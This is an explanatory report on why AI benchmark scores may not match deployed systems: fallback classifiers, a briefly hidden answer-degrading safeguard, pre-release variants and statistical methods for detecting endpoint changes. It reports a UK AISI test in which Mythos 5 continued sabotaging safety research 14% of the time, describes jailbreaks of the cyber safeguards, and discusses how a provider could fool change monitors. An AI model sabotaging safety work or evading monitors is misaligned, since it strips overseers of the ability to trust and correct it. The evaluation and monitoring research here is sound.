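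When the classifiers rarely fire, it makes little difference which of the two models a score is reported for. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored 80% and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, and both scored 85.0% on a test of computer use. But most rows of Anthropic's summary table give a score for only one of them. For example, the 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam (without tools) is Mythos 5's score. Anthropic labels the columns clearly, but a Fable 5 customer who relies on that score is using a result from a configuration they can't buy.

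### What the independent scores measured

Outside evaluators could generally access only Fable 5, and they disagreed about how to score it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes what four of them did.

Artificial Analysis, which compares models across many benchmarks, counted the fallback answers as Fable 5's own. About 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index fell back, most of them science questions, and Fable 5 came first with 64.9. Customers can use this score to judge how good the answers will be with fallback switched on, but it is less informative about the Fable 5 model itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and scored 53%, so up to 9 of those 53 points could come from Opus 4.8's answers.

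Vals AI, another testing company, published one score with fallback and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% by the first method and 55.56% by the second, which took it from second place to 94th. With a little arithmetic, the two numbers also reveal how often it refused. Let $r$ be the share of questions that Fable 5 declined. The gap of 37.62 points comes from questions that it declined and Opus 4.8 then got right, so $r$ is at least 37.6%. Fable 5 itself correctly answered 55.56% of the questions, so $r$ can't be more than 44.4%. Its accuracy on the questions that it did answer was therefore

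$$\frac{0.5556}{1-r},\qquad\text{which lies between } 89\%\text{ and }100\%.$$

The 55.56% mostly measures how many science questions get past the filter. A developer who calls the API with default settings can use it to estimate how often a correct answer will come back, but it doesn't measure how much physics the model knows. The filter had much less effect across the whole Vals Index, where counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

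The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, where flagged tasks switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. This affected about 35% of tasks. Claude Code recorded each switch in its logs and not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to separate the "untouched" tasks from the rest. On the untouched ones, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Tasks that involved a switch had a pass rate of 17.6%, and the composite rate was 22.0%. (These figures don't quite fit together. With 35% of tasks switched, the composite should be about 21.0%, so the evaluators presumably used different sets of tasks or weighted them differently.)

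The score on untouched tasks is the closest measure of how well Fable 5 works on its own, but only for the kinds of task that the filter lets through. Because the filter removes particular kinds of task, a score on the rest isn't comparable with another model's score on the whole test. The evaluators avoided this by also scoring the other models on the untouched tasks.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users of the model to let the company keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The foundation didn't want to hand over its private test questions.

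Anthropic ran its own cyber evaluations on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. Those scores measure what the model can do without them, which is relevant to the vetted partners and to the risk of theft, since someone who stole the weights would not have to use Anthropic's classifiers.

The Batch is right that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly on tasks that the filter blocks, but Agents' Last Exam shows that its general conclusion is too strong for other tasks. The Batch also warns that Anthropic could retune the classifiers at any time, which proved to be the more lasting problem.

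Safety results also depend on which system was tested. In Anthropic's main alignment audit, AI investigators ran about 2,900 investigations of the bare Mythos 5. A smaller audit, with about 440 investigations per model, tested Fable 5 with Anthropic's early-June classifiers and the fallback on. Fable 5 seemed harder to misuse than Opus 4.8, but its requests fell back to Opus in more than half of the conversations, so the finding applies to the two models and the classifiers together. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk assessment that Fable 5's overall behaviour is generally a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's.

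### A limit that users could not see

The first version of the system card described a safeguard that the launch announcement left out. When someone asked Fable 5 for help developing frontier language models, for example with large-scale training systems or AI chip design, Anthropic would weaken the answers by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, or adding a small set of fine-tuned weights. Fable 5 would keep answering under its own name, and users would not be told. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, quotes the system card's passage on this safeguard in full.

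For an evaluator, this is worse than a fallback because it changes the configuration for particular requests and leaves no trace in the response. The 0.03% figure could also understate the effect on an evaluation, since a benchmark of AI research engineering could consist largely of the requests that the safeguard targeted. A tester who got a low score could not tell whether the model lacked ability or its performance had been deliberately suppressed.

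Anthropic gave several reasons for having a limit. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and a technical limit would also hold back the people most willing to break those terms. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cited national security, because it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their own chips.

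*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limit. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could launch sooner and with very few false positives.

The essay on silent safeguards offers a related defence. Automated searches for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a safeguard) rely on feedback about whether each attempt worked, and an attacker learns much less from a slightly worse answer than from a message saying the request was blocked. But the essay also points out that this argument applies at least as well to cyberattacks, where Anthropic had chosen visible blocks.

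Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his weblog on 10 June, and criticism spread quickly. Some critics objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have access. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic has the right to impose the visible cyber and biology filters, but calls the hidden one the damaging part. The essay on silent safeguards argues that users can't report false positives they can't see, so Anthropic would lose the feedback it needs to correct the filter. The filter could also grow without anyone outside noticing. The essay adds that safety researchers, whose work often resembles frontier development, couldn't tell whether the limit applied to them.

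Within about a day, Anthropic told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It promised that from that week flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 or, in the API, return a reason for the refusal. The limit itself stayed, and users could expect more false positives. One commenter on the essay was soon switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. They wrote that the work was good enough that they would not have detected the switch without the notice.

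For evaluation purposes, the critics were right about the secrecy. Anthropic said in the system card that it would weaken some answers but gave readers no way to find out which ones. Anyone who ran AI research tasks on Fable 5 in its first days still can't separate the affected answers from the others. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage. The card's changelog records the revision, and a section on model welfare still mentions the earlier method, but a reader who wants the original wording has to find an old copy or a quotation. Evaluators who cite a system card should therefore keep a copy of the version current on the day of the test.

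### What the response now records

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of its developer documentation, explains how a tester can find out which model answered. A refusal comes back as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Its content may be empty. Evaluation software that checks only for error codes won't detect the refusal and will probably mark the empty answer as wrong.

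If the developer has turned on fallback on Anthropic's servers, the response contains three records. The model field names the model that produced the returned message. A fallback block marks where one model took over from another and gives both models' names and the category of the refusal. A list in the usage data has an entry for every attempt, including refusals. Testers still have to rely on Anthropic's own account of its service, but these records give them much more information than an opaque fingerprint string does.

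A tester needs to check the model field and the usage list for every turn, because counting fallback blocks can miss turns that the fallback model answered. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered. No classifier declines these later turns, so they carry no fallback block.

This "sticky" routing could also spoil repeated trials. Anthropic recognises a conversation by a hash of its earlier content, and keeps a separate record for each customer organisation. If a tester's first run switches to the fallback model, later runs that replay the same opening messages within the hour may go directly to that model. Another organisation that replays the same messages could start with Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so requests may go to Fable 5 again at any time.

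The answer can also depend on whether the tester receives it as a stream or all at once. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text Fable 5 has already written, and the first event in the stream has already named Fable 5 as the model. Without streaming, Anthropic discards the partial text and the fallback model starts from scratch.

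Several other settings affect who answers:

- With default fallback, Anthropic chooses the replacement according to the category of refusal. It doesn't publish the routing for each model and can change it. A tester who names the fallback models in the request avoids this uncertainty.
- If the fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit, the original refusal comes back instead. The same test could therefore score lower at a busy time.
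- Server-side fallback doesn't work for batch jobs, and it doesn't carry over to model calls that an agent's tools make.
- A prompt that tells the model to write out its reasoning in the answer can trigger a refusal of its own, with no recommended fallback. Evaluators often ask for exactly this, for instance with a scratchpad that the model fills in before it answers.

These fields identify the model that answered but not the version of the classifier that made the decision. Anthropic changed the classifiers several times in the model's first two months.

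### The same name after a withdrawal

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) was calling claude-fable-5 about once a minute and published the log. He got a normal reply just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time and, a minute later, an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. Because of the error, nobody could mistake another model's answers for Fable 5's during the suspension.

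Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on 1 July with different safeguards. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had acted after Amazon researchers got around the cyber safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A coding score from early June may therefore be too high for the July system, even though the identifier was the same and Anthropic reported no change to the weights.

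The biology safeguards then changed in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced a retrained classifier that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. By then the fallback model was Opus 5, because Anthropic had set up the apps to use the most recent Opus model. Fable 5's configuration in effect contained an alias, so a new Opus release could change the answers Fable 5 users got without any change to Fable 5 or its classifiers.

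By 7 August, the name had referred to at least four announced configurations: the launch version with the hidden limit, the version with the visible limit, the July version with the stricter cyber classifier, and the August version with the looser biology classifier. Vals AI's GPQA result of 55.56% dates from June and probably understates what an API user would have got after the August change. Nobody can work out the new score from the old one, because Anthropic's 85% figure applies to traffic on its own products, not to GPQA questions.

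Anthropic has since put classifiers that can decline requests on more of its models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Readers can infer which safeguards to expect from the names Fable and Mythos, but not from the name Opus, so for an Opus score they have to look for a statement of whether the safeguards were on. The safeguards can also depend on the account, because Anthropic gives verified life scientists access to Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

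In the system card for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic compares Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5 on cyber tests such as ExploitBench, so the Mythos results again come from a configuration that the general public can't use. The filter on the public version, Fable 5.1, allows some searching for source code vulnerabilities that Fable 5 blocked, so a cyber refusal rate measured on Fable 5 doesn't apply to Fable 5.1. For general benchmarks, a reader should look for a note like the one on Anthropic's first Fable 5 table, which says that Fable's scores include answers from the fallback model.

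### Variants tested before release

With Fable 5, the public at least got the weights that Anthropic had tested. But OpenAI confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the one it had previewed in December 2024. The foundation reported that the preview scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI test within the foundation's cost limit, and 87.5% with far more computing. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium when the foundation tested it.

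FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, produced a similar gap. In December, OpenAI announced a score of over 25% for the preview, but in April, Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a stronger scaffold, and that the two tests used different selections of problems. Because of these other differences, the gap doesn't measure how much weaker the released model was, though it does show that a buyer in April could not rely on the December score.

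In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, as a note in its announcement mentioned. The version whose weights Meta released came 32nd when LMArena added it to the ranking. The second-place result was real, but few people who downloaded Maverick would have guessed that it belonged to a different version. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to please human voters.

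Private testing of many variants causes another problem, and this one remains even if the provider releases exactly the version that it tested. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite earlier research which found that Meta had tested 27 Llama 4 variants on a voting platform before one release and published the best. The best of many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. If 27 variants were all exactly as good as a competitor and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would beat it by a margin that normally occurs only 5% of the time would be

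$$1-0.95^{27}\approx 75\%.$$

Real variants come from the same base model and tend to get the same questions wrong, so luck raises the top score less than it would among independent variants. Yang and Chen calculate that, in the scenarios they consider, 27 related variants call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the winning margin must be large enough that a single variant would reach it by luck only about 1% of the time if the correction is for 5 variants, or about 0.3% if it is for 19.

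An outsider usually doesn't know how many variants a provider tested or how similar they were, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a published margin could withstand at each possible degree of similarity. In one of their examples, the margin holds up for as many as 17 variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56, but not for 27. The calculation assumes that the provider fixed the set of variants beforehand, so its guarantee would not apply if Meta had used the votes on one variant to design the next.

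Many leaderboard positions mean little even before any correction for hidden variants. By their method, 391 of 394 comparisons between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard lacked statistical support without that correction. Selection matters mainly for the few margins large enough to look convincing.

### What pre-release reports say about the version tested

System cards now often include results from outside organisations that tested the model before launch. To apply such a result to the public model, a reader needs to know which checkpoint (a saved state of the weights during training) the testers had, which safeguards were on, and how either differed from the release. The revised card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 starts with a good general rule that its results come from the final version unless it says otherwise, but many of the most important safety tests are exceptions.

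| Test | What the testers used | Relation to the release, as the card gives it |
|---|---|---|
| METR, ability to automate AI research | A pre-release snapshot, through the API | Not stated |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber ability | "Early checkpoints" | Not stated |
| UK AI Security Institute, sabotage of safety research | A pre-release checkpoint | Not stated |
| UK AI Security Institute, jailbreaks | Fable 5's cyber safeguards | Final launch version |
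| Gray Swan, public jailbreak contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Same classifier, but another model and a separately trained probe |
| Trials of help with biological and chemical weapons | An earlier version without harmlessness training | Anthropic expected similar abilities but didn't compare them |

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, ran its snapshot on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It judged that the model was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, and said a more confident assessment would need more time and information. The passage Anthropic prints doesn't give the snapshot's date, label or reasoning setting. The public model name appears in square brackets, which suggests that Anthropic substituted it for another name METR had used. The edit makes the passage easier to read, but if the original name was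 a checkpoint label, it removed the most useful clue to what METR had tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gives more detail in its report on sabotage. It tested at temperature 1.0 with a very high reasoning setting and had access to the model's full reasoning. In one test, it gave each model a transcript in which an AI had already begun to undermine a safety research project. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The institute reran its tests on the release versions of the three older models but had only a pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5. Nothing in the card suggests that the final version behaved differently, but readers will associate the 14% with Mythos 5 even though it comes from a version that may never have been deployed.

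The jailbreak test has the closest link to the release because UK AISI attacked the final launch version of the cyber safeguards. Within hours it had a jailbreak that worked on single questions, and after about two more days it could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task past the safeguards. The finding closely reflected the public system on 9 June but was out of date by 1 July, when Anthropic introduced the new classifier.

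An announcement can omit a qualification that the technical document includes, as happened with the Gray Swan contest. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic told the public that an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreaks (single techniques that unlock most forbidden tasks) in over 1,000 hours of testing. According to the system card, those hours, with about 100,000 attempts, came from the public contest, where people attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. The private contest on Fable 5 had received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. The Opus 4.8 results are reasonable evidence about the classifier that both models share. They are weaker evidence about the probe that protected Fable 5, because a probe reads a model's internal activations and Anthropic had trained a separate one for Opus 4.8.

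The weapons trials matter most because they bear on Anthropic's decision about how dangerous the model is. Experts in these trials used an earlier version from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse harmful requests, which makes sense because a refusal would hide what information the model could give. Anthropic then concluded that the final model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but described this as "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it expected the two versions to be "broadly similar", which is weak support for such a close judgment. It already had automated virology tests, and running even one of them on both versions would have given readers some evidence of how well the trial results apply to the final model.

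The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the July change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both sets of safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". This is the only outside test in the case that covers two successive versions. An auditor would want such a test after a modification, whether or not the law requires it. But Anthropic's summary gives no scores, test dates or version labels, so a reader can't tell whether the stricter classifier performed better than the one it replaced.

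## Can outside queries show that a system has changed?

A tester who can't rely on names or metadata can still compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. (An endpoint is the address at which one provider serves one model.) This requires only access to the endpoint and some saved answers, not a trusted copy of the model. Researchers have made the comparison cheap enough to run every hour, and it works well for detecting changes. But failing to detect a change is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, and showing that nothing important has changed requires a different kind of test.

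### The two-sample test

The tester has to compare two distributions of responses using only a sample from each. Let $P$ be the endpoint's distribution of responses in March and $Q$ its distribution in May. A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that $P=Q$, meaning that the endpoint's behaviour has not changed. The tester chooses a measure of how much the two samples differ, then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if $P=Q$. If the p-value is below a threshold set beforehand, often 5%, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

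A permutation test finds the p-value by shuffling the labels "March" and "May", which are arbitrary if nothing has changed. The tester pools all the responses, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the gap between the groups. After many such splits, the p-value is the share with a gap at least as large as the one between the actual March and May responses.

Ordinary noise can look like a change unless runs from different days are compared with runs from the same day. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) used a hosted model to rank ten candidates, and decided in advance that 99% of their requests should return the same ranking the next day. Only 78 of 100 did. They then sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days, and found that the rankings varied about as much within a day as between days. Two runs from the same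 day typically agreed on 80.5% of the rankings, and two runs from different days on 80.0%. There are 252 ways to split the ten runs into two groups of five, and 98% of them gave a difference at least as large as the one between the actual days.

The noise level can vary from day to day. In a later round over five days, same-day agreement was 78.0% on the least stable day and between 80.0% and 82.5% on the others. Nothing Zhu and Zhang recorded identified that least stable day in advance. A baseline measured in a single afternoon can therefore overstate or understate an endpoint's usual noise.

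### Tracking log probabilities

A sampled token shows only which token came up. Log probabilities also show how close the alternatives were, so a tester needs far fewer of them to notice a shift. Chauvin and colleagues built a monitor on this, called log-probability tracking, which works as follows:

1. Send the endpoint a single letter, "x", and ask for one token of output with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
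2. Repeat this $N$ times on each of the two occasions.
3. List every token that appears in any response. If a response lacks one of these tokens, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that response, because the missing token can't have scored higher.
4. Average each token's log probability over each occasion, and take the absolute difference between the two averages.
5. Average these differences over all the tokens, and use a permutation test to find the p-value.

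In symbols, if $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ on the two occasions and $n$ is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, and their averages are −0.5 and −1.2 in March, then −0.6 and −1.0 in May. Then $S=(0.1+0.2)/2=0.15$. Whether 0.15 is large depends on how much the averages fluctuate when the system has not changed, which the shuffling estimates.

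A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and quantization usually alter nearly all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its answer to almost any prompt. Longer prompts of up to 33 tokens improved detection only marginally.

Chauvin and colleagues created a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. It takes an open model and produces 58 altered versions. Some were trained for 1 to 512 more steps, either on all the weights or through LoRA, a technique that uses less compute and trains a small add-on. Others had some weights deleted or random noise added. The researchers ran the benchmark on five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, and mixed their probes with other traffic to reproduce the noise of a busy server.

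Each method's score is its AUC, the probability that a comparison involving a real change gets a higher test statistic than one involving no change. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The costs below are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
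| Benchmark test | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the top two AUCs overlap, so the average score alone doesn't establish that log-probability tracking detects more than the algebra questions do. Its advantage is clearer for some kinds of change. It could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra test required the deletion of one in 16 and Model Equality Testing required half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

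The $0.14 pays for one request an hour. A test in the benchmark used ten responses from each side of the comparison, so a monitor on this budget needs several hours to gather as much evidence about a new configuration. That is still quick and cheap enough for anyone to monitor every endpoint that returns log probabilities.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues ran the monitor on 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

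These counts depend heavily on the alarm rule. An hourly test with a 5% threshold would produce about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. The researchers instead compared each run of 24 hourly samples with the 24 before it, and raised an alarm only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Since these are natural logarithms, an $S$ of 1.0 means a typical token's probability had changed by a factor of about 2.7. In the laboratory the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but a shift that small would almost certainly not have set off the field alarm. OpenAI's count of zero therefore means that the monitor found no large, abrupt shift. A change introduced gradually over a week might also have avoided an alarm, because the rule compares each day with the day before and not with a fixed baseline.

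An alarm doesn't identify the cause. The researchers asked four providers about early suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One alarm, on an endpoint hosted by Chutes, probably came from a cosmetic edit to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The names of the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not.

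*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detected a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. This was a new configuration by the strictest standard of sameness, but the switch may not have affected a refusal rate or a coding score. A detected change is a good reason to repeat an evaluation, but it doesn't show that the old result no longer holds.

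Leshin and colleagues' monitor compares the system with a stored baseline, which suits an evaluator's question better than comparing one day with the next. Each check sends 800 short requests and uses a permutation test to compare the first tokens of the answers with the baseline. The monitor combines evidence from successive checks, using a statistical method suited to continuous testing, so it can eventually detect a small but lasting difference. In controlled trials, it detected a new model version, new serving software and quantization at the next hourly check, but it took 18 checks to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. After each alarm, the monitor replaces its baseline with the latest answers, so an evaluator who wants to keep comparing with March has to store the March answers separately.

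Some endpoints may change too often to provide a stable baseline. In November 2025, almost every check of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct at the host DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. A result measured through DeepInfra that month comes from a shifting set of configurations, and an auditor would learn little from an alarm the following month.

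### A quiet model with many fingerprints

Chauvin and colleagues detected little change in OpenAI's models in 2025, which looks odd beside the many fingerprint strings that Ristea and Mavroudis collected from OpenAI's model names in 2026. Both studies included the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The first detected no change in it between June and December 2025, and the second collected 129 strings under the same name between March and May 2026.

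The two studies cover periods that don't overlap, so they can't show that the strings changed while the behaviour stayed the same. The strings may have been steadier in 2025, or the log probabilities less steady in 2026. Together, the results suggest only that a new string doesn't necessarily mean a large change in behaviour.

The log-probability averages could also hide differences between machines. If OpenAI spread requests over the same mix of slightly different machines every day, the averages would hardly change, even though two successive requests could reach different configurations. The monitor would correctly show no change in the overall service, but a tester who sent only a few requests might still get unrepresentative answers.

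Zhu and Zhang made a more direct, small-scale comparison by sorting responses from one OpenAI model by fingerprint, and saw 19 different strings in a day. Pairs of responses with the same string had identical rankings 85.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% for pairs with different strings, so a matching string did not make identical rankings more likely. DeepSeek returned one constant string, which included the software build and numerical precision, but its rankings still agreed only 87.9% of the time. On the endpoint where 22 of 100 rankings had changed overnight, all the recorded metadata was the same on both days. For this task at least, metadata did not reliably show whether behaviour had changed.

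### Using prompts where two tokens tie

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such endpoints, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), that needs only the output tokens. It relies on border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.

The formula for token probabilities shows why ties are useful. At temperature $T$, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens with logits $z_1$ and $z_2$ is

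$$\frac{P_1}{P_2}=e^{(z_1-z_2)/T}.$$

If the logits are equal, the ratio is 1 at any temperature above zero and each token comes up half the time. Suppose a small change to the weights raises $z_1$ by 0.01. At temperature 1 the split becomes 50.25% to 49.75%, too small a change to notice in a few samples. At temperature 0.001 the ratio becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the endpoint almost always returns the first token. With an ordinary prompt that has one clear favourite, lowering the temperature makes a small change to the weights harder to detect, because the favourite's probability approaches 100% and the change no longer affects the output. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any change if there is a tie, and falls to zero if there isn't.

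Ties are easy to find in practice because computers round numbers and server noise can tip a near-tie either way, even though exact ties should almost never occur among real numbers. B3IT sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. Three attempts reveal an even two-way tie 75% of the time. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. On two others, the provider hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token it produced.

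The tester then samples each border input 50 times to record which tokens tie, and three more times whenever they want to check for a change. In the simplest version of the test, the tester raises an alarm if any token appears in one set of answers and not in the other. If $k$ tokens tie, with $n_1$ reference samples and $n_2$ later ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_1}+k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_2}.$$

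With two tied tokens, 50 reference samples and three later ones, this gives

$$2\left(\tfrac12\right)^{50}+2\left(\tfrac12\right)^{3}\approx 0+0.25=25\%.$$

The first term is practically zero because 50 samples will almost certainly include both tokens. The second is the chance that all three later samples give the same token, like three coin tosses all landing the same way. So a single prompt gives a false alarm about a quarter of the time.

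The risk of missing a change depends on what the change does to the tie. If only one of the two tokens can now appear, the test misses the change with probability at most $(1/2)^{50}$. If the tie is partly broken, so that one token appears 90% of the time, there is a 27% chance that three samples will still include both tokens and the test will raise no alarm. If the change leaves the tie intact, the test can't detect it.

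Using more prompts makes a missed change less likely, but it also produces more false alarms if a mismatch on any one prompt counts as a change. With five prompts, an unchanged endpoint sets off an alarm in about $1-0.75^5\approx 76\%$ of checks. For long-term monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues used a stricter rule. They measured the total variation distance between the old and new answers to each prompt, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' frequencies. It is 0 if the frequencies match and 1 if the two sets of answers have no token in common. They counted a change only if the average distance over the prompts, usually five, stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four.

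With even ties, three matching samples give a distance of about 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17. Noise alone can raise the average to 0.5 only if all five prompts produce three matching samples on the same day, which has a probability of $0.25^5$, or about 0.1%. Four such days in a row would be extremely unlikely. But a change that only broke all five ties would also give an average of about 0.5, right at the threshold, so the rule is most reliable for changes that introduce new tokens. It would also miss brief faults, such as the 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4.1.

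In 23 days of daily checks, the researchers identified 8 changes among 53 endpoints. They matched one to a public announcement that the hosting company Together AI had begun sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model, on 29 January 2026. This match shows that the method can detect a real substitution without the provider's help. Two more changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other hosts. The researchers tentatively link these to a Together AI notice about the same model, but the link is weak because the notice covered only Together AI's own service. The other five changes have no known cause.

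On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 for about $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that used only output tokens reached 0.88 for $67. B3IT's main practical drawback is that each endpoint needs its own border inputs, and the tester may have to find new ones after a change.

Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures very close to it. The difference is unexplained, but providers may have programmed zero as a special case. If so, probes at temperature zero could run through slightly different software from ordinary users' requests, and a change might affect one and not the other.

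### What a first token can't reveal

Both methods send very short, harmless prompts and look at one output token. Chauvin and colleagues' paper on log probabilities acknowledges that this would miss a change that shortened answers by making the model more likely to stop early. It considers such cases rare because most realistic changes would also affect the first token. That is reasonable for changes to the weights, but hosted systems have other layers that change often. A misuse classifier should not react to the letter "x", so a provider could halve or double its refusal rate without changing the log probabilities. Anthropic's adjustments to Fable 5's classifiers in July and August 2026 were changes outside the weights, as was the model's short-lived hidden limit on help with AI development.

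Outside monitoring can also miss a routing fault because few requests are affected. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If each request had independently had that chance of being misrouted, a monitor sending 24 requests a day would have had a $1-0.992^{24}\approx 17.5\%$ chance of reaching a wrong server at least once on a given day, and one unusual response would barely have changed a daily average. But because the routing was sticky, one monitoring account might have seen no errors for weeks while another user saw them in most responses.

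A tester can reduce these gaps by choosing probes that test the layer of the system the claim depends on. These could be requests close to the filter's threshold for a refusal rate, or long documents for a long-document score. Such probes cost more than a single letter, and they still cover only the accounts and routes the tester uses.

A provider could also deceive the monitor. A single "x" sent every hour is easy to recognise, and a provider could keep answering it from the old system. More subtly, Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider tuning a new configuration to give the old answers to the probes it expects. They conclude that no set of probes can reliably detect changes by a provider that has optimised against it, though testers can make this harder by varying their accounts, locations and prompts so that the probes look like ordinary traffic. There is no sign that any provider has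 done this to either monitor. Still, an auditor who doesn't trust the provider shouldn't treat a record of no detected changes as proof that the system stayed the same.

All of these methods also need earlier samples for comparison. If nobody sampled an endpoint in March, queries in May cannot show whether it has changed since then. An evaluator's own saved answers can sometimes serve as a baseline if the settings are known, and a public monitor may have covered the endpoint. Leshin and colleagues publish their monitor's results on a website, and Chauvin plans another. But a baseline taken a month after the evaluation cannot reveal changes made during that month.

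### Showing that a difference is small

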